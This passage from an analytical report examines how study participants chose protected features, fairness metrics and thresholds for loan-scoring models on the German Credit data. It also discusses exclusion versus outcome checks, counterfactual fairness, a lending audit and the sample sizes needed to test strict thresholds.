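But P16 followed the rule only when choosing features, not when ranking them. The final list, in order, was telephone, gender, job, instalment rate, length of residence, loan duration, property and age. If age does not matter, then under the rule it should rank near the top, and certainly above the instalment rate, which bears directly on whether someone can afford a loan. The swap also happened after participants had chosen metrics, so age never received a metric or a threshold.

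#### Other loan studies

Taka and colleagues provide a further check, because they let people change how much weight a loan model gave to each feature. In the first of their two studies, 49 people did so. Many of the changes fit the rule:

- Thirty-nine people changed the weight of car ownership, and on average they cut it by 63%.
- Twenty-eight people changed gender, with an average cut of 73%.
- The 22 who changed income raised it by 313% on average, to about four times its original weight.
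- The 23 who changed property ownership raised it by 283%.

However, the people who adjusted age raised its weight by 63% on average, and those who adjusted marital status raised it by 134%, although under the rule both personal features should count for less. In the second study, with 66 people, the average change was an increase of 5% for car ownership and a cut of 2% for age. These averages may be near zero because increases and cuts cancelled out, which would indicate disagreement rather than indifference. Together with the ranking study, these results suggest that people often reason from relevance but disagree about which personal features are relevant. For example, someone who believes that a 50-year-old is a safer borrower than a 20-year-old would consider age relevant and give it more weight.

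### Changes of order

Ten of the 26 participants changed their lists in the last task. Nine reordered the features they already had, and P16 replaced one feature with age. The published count of 20 participants who chose age includes P16.

The changes were small. Eight of the nine moved only one feature, and seven of those moves were within the top three. Five people raised an unprotected feature. One of them moved dependents into the top three, and another moved loan purpose there. Three people raised a protected or sensitive feature, including one who put foreign-worker status above telephone and one who put age above purpose.

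Seven participants explained their changes by saying that a feature had little relevance to the decision, so people mostly applied the same reasoning when they reconsidered their rankings, but they reached different answers. One person put foreign-worker status above telephone and another moved purpose up, which shifted the balance between protected and unprotected features in opposite directions. The changes in this last task could reflect learning or unsettled views, but they had little effect on the overall results, including the tally of first places.

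Faulty data may have influenced some of the moves, since participants made them after seeing the model's results on the 1994 version of the German Credit data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that this version reverses the codes for foreign-worker status, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. A participant who opened the pie chart for this feature would presumably have seen a bank in southern Germany lending almost entirely to foreign workers. Any disadvantage to foreign workers would also have appeared as an advantage. The coding of gender is unreliable too, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. These errors don't affect people's reasons for wanting to protect foreign workers or women, but anyone who moved either feature because the gap between its groups looked large or small was responding to a gap that may not exist.

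### Redrawing the groups

Choosing a feature leaves open which people to protect. The ranking study defined the groups in advance. Choosing age meant protecting people under 25, and the software sorted the values of other features into at most four groups. In the criteria study, participants could define the groups themselves. Luo and colleagues describe four steps that participants typically followed, though not everyone took every step and many went back and forth between them.

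1. **Exploring the features.** Fifteen of the 18 participants went through the list to find out what the model knew about people and what each item meant.
2. **Taking a point of view.** Sixteen considered who might suffer from bias, either by thinking about other people or by thinking about themselves.
3. **Picking out features.** All 18 identified features that needed attention. Half of them wanted some of these kept out of the model altogether.
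4. **Redrawing groups.** Thirteen decided which values of a feature marked out the people who needed protection.

Sixteen participants took the second step. Thirteen of them put themselves in someone else's position, and six of these thought of historical biases, such as those against women. Only five drew on a disadvantage of their own, so at least two people did both. One of the five was an immigrant who attributed an earlier rejection to being an immigrant.

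The ranking study's lists also give little sign that people mainly protected themselves. Seven of the ten participants under 25 listed age, compared with 13 of the 16 older participants. The oldest, who was 76, left it out. Seven of the 11 men put gender first, as did seven of the 15 women. Self-interest is harder to rule out for foreign-worker status, because the study recruited in Glasgow and only three of the 26 participants were British. Eighteen of the other 23 listed it, but so did all three British participants. With so few participants, these comparisons can show only that people had no strong tendency to choose features that would help them.

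When free to define groups themselves, 13 of the 18 participants defined someone to protect by an attribute that anti-discrimination law does not cover. Of the 15 criteria that applied a ready-made metric, only two concerned protected features, one age and the other gender. The other 13, including one that protected unskilled workers, used unprotected features and came from just six people. These counts understate how much participants cared about protected features, because many dealt with gender or foreign-worker status in other ways, by combining metrics or by writing rules about what the model may use.

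Some participants kept a protected feature but changed the group. One protected people under 25 and also people over 65, where research on this dataset usually protects only the young. Another said that the usual targets of discrimination are 18 to 25, "maybe up to 30". This kind of choice can change the result of a fairness check a good deal. Suppose a model rates 100 applicants as follows:

| Age | Applicants | Rated good | Share rated good |
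|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 25 to 65 | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Over 65 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

If a single cutoff at age 25 defines the protected group, the young get good ratings 60% of the time and everyone else 75% of the time (60 of 80), a gap of 15 percentage points. The oldest applicants' poor ratings lower the comparison group's average, which makes the young look better off than they are. If the protected group includes both the young and the old, 53% of its members (16 of 30) get good ratings, compared with 80% of everyone else, a gap of 27 points. The model and its ratings are the same in both cases, but a person who tolerated gaps of up to 20 points would call the model fair under the first definition and unfair under the second.

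Participants also narrowed groups by combining features. The participant who protected both ends of the age range also wrote a criterion that compared foreign workers with other applicants only among people with bad credit who wanted loans of up to 24 months. Narrow groups can reveal unfairness that a broad average hides, but they contain fewer people. In a group of five, changing one person's rating shifts the share with that rating by 20 percentage points.

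Participants sometimes wanted to protect groups that the data did not distinguish. For example, some chose people with more than two dependents, whom a refusal might hurt most. The German Credit data record dependents in only two categories, which the 1994 version labels as one and two, so under those labels no applicant has more than two. The software created artificial applicants for empty groups, but checking them shows only how the model would rate invented people, not whether the bank's records contain any unfairness towards large families.

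## Do people want a feature kept out of the model, or its effect on outcomes checked?

Someone who says "protect gender" might mean that the bank's model must never use gender, or that somebody should compare the loans women and men get and object if the gap is too large. These requests conflict because a bank that never records gender can be sure its model doesn't use it, but nobody can count how many women the bank turned away.

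While thinking aloud, P1, a participant in the criteria study, asked, "Why do you need to collect data such as gender", and suggested that it would be fair not to collect it. She then allowed that a bank might want the data afterwards for statistics, but she would still leave it out of training. P6, in the same study, was more comfortable giving the model gender, as long as it made the same prediction for two people who differed only in gender.

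### What participants asked for

The ranking study covered only outcome checks, so Luo and colleagues set aside the answers of the four participants who cared only about ability to repay, and three others' wishes to keep certain features out of training. Seven of the 30 participants therefore reasoned at least partly about inputs, although the software gave them no way to record it. The share would probably be higher if participants were asked directly.

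The ability-to-repay view is a strict form of exclusion. Someone who holds it rejects every feature that isn't evidence of ability to repay, including features nobody has thought to object to, whereas banning only gender and telephone leaves the other 18 features in place. P5, one of the four, thought it fairest to put everyone through the same test with the same features, and remarked that a bank does not act "on the basis of morality only".

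The same person can also want a feature kept out of the model and outcomes checked. P22 was among the three who wanted some features kept out of training, but he also wanted foreign workers to get good ratings at the same rate as natives. Checking that requires knowing who the foreign workers are.

The criteria study gives a better idea of how common each view is, because participants could write rules about the model's inputs as well as its results. Luo and colleagues counted 47 criteria from 18 people:

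| Type of criterion | Criteria | People who wrote at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 29 | 14 |
| Procedural | 18 | 12 |
| – demanding that features be excluded | 10 | 9 |
| – setting other rules for using features | 8 | 8 |

Eight people wrote both outcome and procedural criteria, six wrote only outcome criteria and four wrote only procedural ones. The software could give a feature a weight of zero but couldn't exclude it from training, so researchers had to program the ten exclusion criteria by hand. Participants therefore didn't get the idea of exclusion from an option in the software, but the researchers' introduction, which covered feature weights and legal protection, may have influenced them.

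The demands for exclusion went beyond the protected features. P11, for example, wrote that gender, foreign-worker status and telephone must all be absent from the training data. Other participants accepted a feature in the data but wanted it to have little or no weight. P16 (a different person from the ranking study's P16) wrote the most detailed published rule of this kind. A model passes only if its feature weights, written $w$, meet all five conditions:

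| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w_{\text{credit history}} \neq 0$ | The model uses credit history |
| $w_{\text{savings}} \neq 0$ | The model uses savings |
| $w_{\text{gender}} = 0$ | Gender may be in the data but has no influence |
| $w_{\text{age}} = 0$ | Age may be in the data but has no influence |
| $w_{\text{credit history}} > w_f$ for every other feature $f$ | Credit history has more weight than anything else |

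The rule compares signed weights rather than their absolute values, so a feature with a weight of −3 counts as less important than credit history with a weight of 1, even though it may affect ratings far more. The rule also doesn't limit outcomes, so a model could meet all five conditions and still refuse most women. But because P16 lets the bank keep gender and age on file, someone could find that out.

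### How exclusion can fail

Researchers call the idea of keeping a protected feature out of the model "fairness through unawareness." Kusner and colleagues define an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use any protected attribute. An algorithm can meet this definition and still be unfair.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of each would repay. Twenty of the men and 60 of the women work part time, and part-time workers are just as likely to repay as full-time workers. The bank's model doesn't use gender, but it approves only people who work full time.

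| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 80 |
| Work full time, so get a loan | 80 | 40 |
| Get a loan and would repay | 64 | 32 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 16 | 48 |

Men get twice as many loans as women. Among people who would repay, 80% of the men get a loan but 40% of the women do, so the model fails equal opportunity by 40 percentage points. It fails demographic parity by the same amount. The lender gains nothing by turning away 64 good borrowers for a reason unrelated to repayment. Nothing in accurate repayment records would lead a model to learn such a rule, but the past decisions of loan officers who distrusted part-time workers might.

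Some outcome metrics also miss the problem. The outcome test shows no gap because 80% of the loans to each group are repaid. Conditional statistical parity shows none if the condition is job type, because the model treats men and women with the same job type alike. So a person who asks for an outcome check still has to choose one that can detect the harm they have in mind.

Excluding features also failed to prevent skewed results in a real system. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested an advertising tool that takes a list of people and finds others like them. The researchers supplied lists skewed by gender, age, race or political leaning, and compared the ordinary tool with a modified version that did not receive those features. Both versions produced skewed audiences. The tool selects people for adverts, not credit, but a lender's model may also contain many features that stand in for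 an excluded one.

### The counterfactual test

Participants in the ranking study chose the counterfactual test most often, and the model in the part-time example scores 100% on it. The software changes only gender, so a woman who works part time becomes a man who works part time, and the model rejects him too. All 200 ratings therefore stay the same.

The test therefore comes close to checking whether a feature is excluded, although a model that includes the feature can also pass if the feature's weight is too small to change anyone's rating from good to bad credit or the reverse. Many participants seem to have wanted something like this. Eight said they were trying to remove the influence of irrelevant features, and P22 said that changing someone's age "shouldn't change things".

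This weakens the ranking study's distinction between answers about outcomes and answers about inputs. The analysis left out one participant's wish to keep telephone out of training but counted another's wish that ratings stay the same when telephone changes, even though a model without the telephone feature would satisfy both.

The original causal definition from Kusner and colleagues is harder to satisfy, because it also counts the effects of gender on other features. In simplified notation, it requires that

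$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$. Here $a$ is the person's actual gender, $a'$ is the other gender, and $x$ is the rest of what the lender knows. $\hat{Y}_{a}$ and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ are the predictions the person would get in each case. For a woman, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Use what the lender knows about her to estimate background facts that it can't observe, such as how much she wants or needs to work.
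2. Change her gender to male.
3. Work out what would follow, including her working hours, and then apply the model.

Suppose gender alone explains why more women than men in the example work part time. If the women had been men, only 20 of them would have worked part time, and the model would have approved 80 of them instead of 40. At least 40 women were denied a loan because they are women, so the model fails.

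Under this definition, the simplest safe option is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect. This is much stricter than deleting the protected attribute itself, which sometimes makes predictions less fair. In the red-car example, the insurer could stop overcharging one race by adding race to its linear model. The model could then separate a preference for red cars linked to race from one linked to aggressive driving, and its predictions would become fair under the causal definition.

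Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, writes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it could hardly be more different from fairness through unawareness. The ranking study's paper explains its metric both ways. One passage holds all other features the same, while another describes a world in which the person belonged to a different group. Participants who had the second meaning in mind got a weaker test than they wanted.

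The simpler version has a practical advantage because anyone with the model and the data can compute it. The causal version requires an account of how gender affects working hours, and Kusner and colleagues accept that such accounts rest on strong assumptions that data cannot fully test.

It might also commit participants to a metric they avoided. If nothing else influences both a person's gender and the features the lender uses, then

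$$\text{women approved} = \text{women who would be approved as men} = \text{men approved}$$

where each term is a share of the group. The first equality is what causal fairness requires, and the second holds because women, had they been men, would have resembled the actual men. The result is demographic parity, which no one in the ranking study chose. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, conclude that the two are basically equivalent.

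Silva replies that causal fairness implies demographic parity only in simple cases, and that parity does not imply causal fairness. For example, a lender could rank women and men separately and approve the top 60% of each group. The approval rates would match, but the data can't show whether a particular woman in the top 60% would have ranked as high among men. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) also derives parity from causal fairness in a simple model of university admissions with no hidden common causes. It adds that parity can mislead there, because overall admission rates can differ even when each department treats men and women alike.

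Some participants in the criteria study added a second test to make up for the weakness of the simpler one. P6 required that changing a person's gender never change the prediction and that men and women get good ratings at the same rate. The model in the part-time example would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

### An audit of a lender that excludes gender and race

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how excluding features can affect borrowers. It audited 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online lender whose model used neither race nor gender. If the model had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have earned roughly the same return, because riskier borrowers would have paid just enough extra interest to cover the losses. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group.

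Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women had paid too much and Black borrowers too little.

The auditors considered whether the lender's caution about risk or borrowers' shopping around could explain the pattern. Men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, so a lender demanding higher returns for risk should have earned more on their loans. The pattern also appeared when the auditors simulated everyone accepting the first offer, so it did not depend on men and Black borrowers being better at shopping around.

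The most likely cause is error in the model's risk estimates. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same features. This model overestimated how often women would default and underestimated how often Black borrowers would. When they added race and gender, the estimates matched the actual default rates in every group. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The chance that the model would rank a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have seen little reason to investigate.

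The corrected model would raise the approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points for women and lower it by 0.5 points for men and 3 points for Black applicants. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would hardly change for women.

So if fairness means matching prices to risk, leaving out gender hurt women at this lender, while leaving out race helped Black borrowers. Someone who wants to protect a group can't tell from the list of inputs whether leaving out a feature will help or hurt that group. The lender had not recorded race or gender, so the audit estimated them from people's names, which may understate the racial gaps. The audit also covers only pricing, so a lender that turned away Black applicants at random but accurately priced the loans it made would pass.

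### The case for exclusion

The same audit can support exclusion. Under the corrected model, a Black borrower could pay more than a White borrower with identical finances, solely because of race. The extra charge would reflect how often other Black borrowers had defaulted, and the borrower could do nothing to avoid it. Someone who thinks a lender should treat each applicant as an individual can accept every number in the audit and still reject the correction. That person values exclusion in itself, whatever its effect on the average woman or Black borrower.

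It is less clear how many people hold this view as a firm principle. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, asked members of the US public, computer scientists and lawyers about algorithms that predict whether defendants are dangerous to release before trial. Most people wanted the algorithms to ignore race and gender, often for moral reasons. But many more accepted using race and gender after reading two paragraphs about how ignoring them could lead to more Black or female defendants being detained. The effect was similar in all three groups.

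Hardly anyone mentioned outcomes when explaining their views in their own words. But when Nyarko and colleagues made people choose between a reason about process and a reason about outcomes, a sizeable minority chose outcomes, and these people accounted for much of the shift away from exclusion. They had supported exclusion as a way to protect people, and their support weakened when they learned that it might not do so. Nyarko and colleagues also cite a study by Harrison and colleagues in which people generally preferred algorithms that ignored race, even if accuracy or the chances of bail were unequal as a result, which fits better with supporting exclusion on principle.

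As far as the published procedure shows, participants in the criteria study did not get this kind of information before they wrote their rules. If they had seen the part-time example, some of the nine who demanded exclusion might have changed their minds, and others might have kept their rule and added an outcome check.

Privacy and distrust are further reasons to exclude a feature, even for people who care only about outcomes. A bank can't leak, sell or misuse data it never collected. Applicants can't see what happens to their answers, so a promise to use them only for fairness checks is hard to verify. People who need a loan may also feel unable to refuse to answer. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar argument that job applicants may not consent freely because employers have so much more power.

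### Keeping the data away from the lender

One way to meet the privacy objections is to check outcomes without giving the lender the data. A method from He and colleagues splits each sensitive answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer on its own. Suppose the code for "woman" is 1, and a trusted third party picks the random number 37. The third party keeps 1 + 37 = 38 and gives the company 1 − 37 = −36. The average of the two is 1, the original code. A joint calculation on both sets of numbers can count how many women and men got a job or a loan, without showing either side anyone's answer.

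This reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. In the version He and colleagues describe, people first give their answers to a service that the third party runs. The third party also picks the random numbers, so it could learn the answers if it cheated.

He and colleagues also surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about such arrangements. They trusted research centres more than companies. When ranking what mattered to them, they emphasised risks, such as what information they would share and how the system would protect it, but when choosing between concrete arrangements, they gave more weight to benefits, such as the fairness goal and payment. Asking for more data even made them more willing to share, possibly because they thought it would make the check more useful. These were hypothetical choices about hiring, so loan applicants might be more guarded in practice.

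Separate storage would suit participants like P4 in the criteria study, who wanted the system to store gender but not let it influence decisions. It would also have exposed the gap in the part-time example, which the bank could close by dropping its rule about working hours, without giving the model gender. The online lender's problem is harder because Coots and colleagues' correction required putting race and gender into the model, and they did not know which other features, if any, would have the same effect. In the lender's case, people who want gender kept out of the model and also want women to pay a price that matches their risk may have to give up one or the other.

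## Which fairness metrics and thresholds do participants attach to their features?

In the ranking study, participants attached a metric and a threshold to 128 of the features on their lists. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a rating stays the same when one feature changes. None of them chose demographic parity, which tests whether equal shares of two groups get good ratings.

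### The 128 pairs

Luo and colleagues report how often participants chose each metric. Their published lists also show how many different people chose it.

| Metric | Pairs | People who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 13 |
| Custom definition | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
| Consistency | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
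| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome test | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Counting pairs makes some metrics look more popular than they were. Two participants account for 14 of the 20 uses of equal opportunity. P23 alone accounts for almost half the uses of consistency, having attached it to eight features. Consistency has the same value whichever feature it is attached to, so P23 in effect wrote the same check eight times, and the order of those features does not affect the result.

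Participants in other studies did not reject demographic parity so completely. When Luo and colleagues collected top-three lists for *EARN Fairness*, nobody put it first, but two people put it third. In the criteria study, it appeared in three of the eight criteria that combined existing metrics, each time with counterfactual fairness. Only two people wrote those three criteria, but the criteria suggest that some people want equal rates of good ratings as one requirement among several. The ranking study's software also told participants about each metric's limitations, which may have put some of them off demographic parity.

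### Different metrics for different features

Twenty of the 26 participants used more than one metric. Eight used two, ten used three and two used four. The other six used a single metric or combination throughout, although one had attached a metric to only one feature and so had no chance to switch.

The next table covers the six features that participants chose most often. The totals leave out features that people listed without a metric.

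| Feature | Counterfactual | Custom | Conditional parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Consistency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Foreign-worker status | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Age | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Telephone | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Dependents | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
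| Loan purpose | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Participants showed the clearest preference for telephone, choosing counterfactual fairness in 6 of its 12 pairs. This fits the complaint that telephones are irrelevant to a loan. Preferences were weaker for the other features. Equalized odds led by one person for foreign-worker status, and conditional statistical parity tied with custom definitions for dependents. Because these numbers are so small, the reasons people gave are better evidence than the counts.

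The five people who chose **equalized odds for foreign-worker status** wanted the metric to cover both good and bad credit risks. P28 called this "more comprehensive". P22 said that foreign workers, "regardless good credit or bad credit, should have the same chance" of a good rating as natives.

P22's words could also describe demographic parity, which requires both groups to get good ratings at the same overall rate. A model can satisfy equalized odds and still fail this test. Suppose 80 of 100 natives and 60 of 100 foreign workers have good credit, and the model gives a good rating to 90% of the good risks and 20% of the bad ones in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds, but 76 natives get a good rating (72 good risks and 4 bad ones) compared with 62 foreign workers (54 and 8), a gap of 14 percentage points.

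The three people who chose **conditional statistical parity for dependents** wanted to compare applicants who were alike in other ways. P25 imagined owning the bank and said it should also look at salary or savings when an applicant has many dependents. P28 thought that dependents might affect other features, and preferred to compare people on those features rather than sort them by whether their credit was actually good or bad.

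P28's observation is also a reason to be careful with this metric. If raising children reduces people's savings, comparing only people with equal savings hides part of the effect of having children on their ratings. A participant in *EARN Fairness* made this objection about age. Older and younger people differ in credit history and employment partly because of their age, so that participant thought it unfair to compare them "under the same condition". Other participants in that study saw conditioning as a strength. One, who had a management job, wanted to be compared with other managers because they thought mixing job types would introduce another kind of discrimination. Both views depend on whether a difference in jobs or savings is itself part of the unfairness, so people have to decide that before they choose the metric.

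### Custom definitions

Most of the custom definitions in the ranking study combined existing metrics, and at least 21 of the 28 included counterfactual fairness. Overall, 20 of the 26 participants used counterfactual fairness, either alone or in combination with other metrics.

For number of dependents, P20 combined counterfactual fairness with equal opportunity. P20 wanted each person's rating to stay the same if their number of dependents changed, and also wanted people who could actually afford a loan to be treated fairly as a group. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other, so asking for both is stricter than asking for one.

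Other combinations added less than their authors may have thought. P2 and P11 paired equal opportunity with the true negative rate, the share of bad risks that the model rates "bad". Every bad risk gets either a good or a bad rating, so a gap between groups in one share is the same gap in the other with its sign reversed:

$$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=0, G=0) - P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=0, G=1) = -\left[r_0(Y=0) - r_1(Y=0)\right]$$

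The expression in the right-hand bracket is predictive equality. If P2 and P11 meant to compare the true negative rate between groups, their definition was equivalent to equalized odds, which participants could already select. Five of the 28 custom definitions were of this kind.

P16 made the opposite mistake of expecting one metric to guarantee another. They combined consistency with counterfactual fairness for gender, and thought that if the model met one, "another metric will also come true". But the lender that rejects part-time workers passes the counterfactual test for gender and fails consistency, because it treats two applicants differently when only their working hours differ.

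In the criteria study, all eight combinations used "and", so the model had to pass every part, although the software also offered looser rules. The same study produced six outcome metrics that were not on the menu. Three of them, from three people, did not compare groups at all. They measured the share of people with good credit whom the model rates "bad":

$$\frac{\text{good risks rated bad}}{\text{all good risks}}$$

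For these three people, fairness at least partly meant not turning away applicants who deserve a loan, whoever they are. The ranking study's four excluded participants expressed much the same idea through the inputs they chose, and the formula is a way to check outcomes for it.

### A study where people kept to one answer

An earlier study, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021), found much less switching. The researchers interviewed eight social-work students and four parents about a model that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In interviews of about 90 minutes, participants thought aloud while exploring synthetic cases based on real ones from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

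The researchers asked about three approaches: leaving a feature out of the model, demographic parity and equalized odds. For each approach, participants said yes or no for five features, namely the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender. Participants said yes to equalized odds 67% of the time, to demographic parity 43% and to leaving the feature out 42%. On average, they gave the same answer for 4.4 of the five features. On equalized odds, everyone gave the same answer for all five, with eight people saying yes and four saying no.

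The figure of 4.4 is only about one above what random answers would give. At least three of five yes-or-no answers must agree, so random answers would average about 3.4. Support for demographic parity also varied by feature. Seven of the 12 participants wanted it for the child's gender but only three for the child's age, because many thought younger children really are at higher risk.

The ranking study's higher rate of switching has a similar problem. Its participants chose one of nine options for each feature, so even people choosing at random would have switched nearly every time. The studies differed in their subject, their menus and the way participants were asked, and any of these could explain the contrast between them. Luo and colleagues take that contrast as support for tools that let people set a metric for each feature. Better evidence for feature-specific choices is that some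 participants explained them, as P25 did for dependents.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a "no" could mean several things. Some participants thought the question was whether equal rates are enough for fairness, others whether fairness requires them, and others whether someone should force the model to produce them. One parent liked the idea of similar rates across groups but answered "no" because they thought a fair algorithm need not have them. Several participants wanted equal accuracy but refused to lower one group's accuracy to get it. Participants in the ranking study were asked how much unfairness they would accept, but the published procedure does not mention showing them how much accuracy would fall if they accepted less.

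### Thresholds

Participants in the ranking study set strict thresholds for the most common pairs:

| Pair | People | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds for foreign-worker status | 5 | 3.2% |
| Conditional statistical parity for dependents | 3 | 3.5% |
| Counterfactual fairness for telephone | 6 | 4.75% |
| Counterfactual fairness for age | 5 | 6% |

These are all well below the 20% that developers often take from US law. But the averages leave out the two most lenient participants, who didn't choose any of these pairs. P24 used equal opportunity with a 20% threshold for all eight features. P7 accepted 40% for gender, foreign-worker status and loan purpose. At the other extreme, P25 set 0.5% for all six features.

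The averages also don't show how much thresholds varied among participants who chose the same feature and metric. For age and counterfactual fairness, three people set thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%, so the other two must have averaged 11%.

Thirteen participants said they wanted to leave some room for unfairness. In *EARN Fairness*, ten of the 18 participants gave this reason, mostly because they thought perfection was impossible. Participants set one threshold for each type of metric, not for each feature. The average thresholds were 9.3% for group metrics, 13% when the groups combined several features, and 92.4% for individual metrics, where 100% is perfect. Four of them said they were more lenient with combined groups because more factors were involved.

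In the criteria study, most thresholds fell between 0% and 20%. P6 chose zero as an ideal but admitted that it was unlikely in practice. Two people rejected a single cutoff. P3 would call a model fair if it met at least 80% of the conditions, "partially fair" from 70% to 79%, and unfair below 59%, but gave no label for the range from 59% to 69%.

### Men and women by length of employment

The ranking study's screen that sorts men and women by length of employment shows how much the verdict can depend on the metric. The last column below gives the standard error of the gap, calculated from the counts on that screen. This is roughly how much the gap would typically vary by chance between samples of applicants.

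| Time in job | Men rated good | Women rated good | Women's lead (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over four years | 74 of 81 (91.4%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| One to four years | 33 of 41 (80.5%) | 16 of 20 (80.0%) | −0.5 | 10.9 |
| Unemployed or under one year | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 16 of 20 (80.0%) | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Everyone | 124 of 145 (85.5%) | 46 of 55 (83.6%) | −1.9 | 5.8 |

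With a threshold of 5%, the model passes demographic parity because men lead by only 1.9 points overall. It fails conditional statistical parity if every band has to pass, because the last band has a 6.1-point gap. That gap favours women, so someone who chose this metric to protect women would see the model fail for rating some women more highly than comparable men. A person who objects only to gaps that hurt women would need a one-sided threshold, but the study's thresholds applied in both directions.

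Two participants chose conditional statistical parity for gender, P20 with a threshold of 1% and P7 with a threshold of 40%. If both had compared people by length of employment, P20 would have called this model unfair and P7 fair.

The failure at 5% also depends on a single applicant. If the model had rated one more woman in the last band "bad", 15 of the 20 (75%) would have had good ratings. The gap would have shrunk from 6.1 points to 1.1, and the model would have passed.

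### How many applicants a strict threshold needs

For the 200 test applicants themselves, the gaps are exact. But a bank or regulator usually wants to know how the model will treat future applicants, and then the 200 are only a sample. For a gap between men and women, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m} + \frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}}$$

where $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men and women with good ratings, and $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of men and women. For everyone together, this gives

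$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{145} + \frac{0.836 \times 0.164}{55}} \approx 0.058$$

or 5.8 percentage points. A 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the data fit anything from a lead of 13 points for men to a lead of 9 or 10 for women. In the last employment band, the margin is 25 points either way.

Most of the thresholds participants set are smaller than these standard errors. A model with no real gap between men and women would show a gap of more than 3 points in about 60% of samples of this size, and so fail a 3% threshold more often than it passed. A model with a real gap of 10 points could also pass by chance.

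To bring the 95% margin for the overall gap down to 3 points, with the same mix of men and women, a test would need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \left(\frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{0.725} + \frac{0.836 \times 0.164}{0.275}\right) \approx 2{,}900$$

applicants, where 0.725 and 0.275 are the shares of men and women. That is almost three times the size of the whole German Credit dataset. The same precision in the last employment band would take about 3,000 people in that band, or about 14,000 applicants in all. Even then, the test could show that the true gap is below 3 points only if the measured gap was close to zero.

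The problem is probably worst for equalized odds for foreign-worker status, the strictest pair in the table of thresholds. Fewer than 5% of borrowers are recorded as natives in the data, so a test set of 200 would probably contain fewer than ten of them, and equalized odds splits them further into good and bad risks. Changing a single rating would then move a group's share by more than ten percentage points, so almost any difference the data could show would exceed the average threshold of 3.2%.

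With a sample as small as 200 cases, an auditor often can't tell whether the model meets a strict threshold, even though the threshold can still be a reasonable statement of what someone wants. The auditor could report the margin of error next to the result and treat "too few cases to tell" as a separate verdict from "fair" and "unfair".

### Why 5% on one metric is not 5% on another

Participants set every threshold on the same scale from 0% to 100%, but a percentage means different things for different metrics. For counterfactual fairness, a 5% threshold allows the ratings of up to ten out of 200 applicants to change when the feature changes. For demographic parity, 5% is the difference between the shares of two groups that get a given rating, which doesn't show which individuals would have got a different one.

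For the ten invented applicants in the first section, the same model departs from the ideal by 0% on demographic parity, 20% on counterfactual fairness, 33% on the outcome test, 50% on equal opportunity and 100% on equalized odds. Equalized odds uses the larger of two gaps, one of which is the equal opportunity gap, so the same threshold is always at least as strict for equalized odds as for equal opportunity.

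Consistency has a narrower range in practice. The ranking study's model gave good ratings to 170 of the 200 test applicants, or 85%. If it had handed out the same number of good ratings at random, the average departure from perfect consistency would have been about

$$2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.255$$

or 25.5%. A threshold of 20% on consistency would therefore pass a model that is not much better than a lottery at treating similar people alike, whereas a 20-point gap between men and women would strike many people as large.

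Sampling error also differs between metrics. The counterfactual test compares each applicant with an altered copy of the same applicant, so it needs no second group. If 5% of 200 ratings change, the standard error is about 1.5 points, roughly a quarter of the standard error for the overall gap between men and women. An auditor therefore needs far fewer people to check a strict threshold on this test than on the overall gap.

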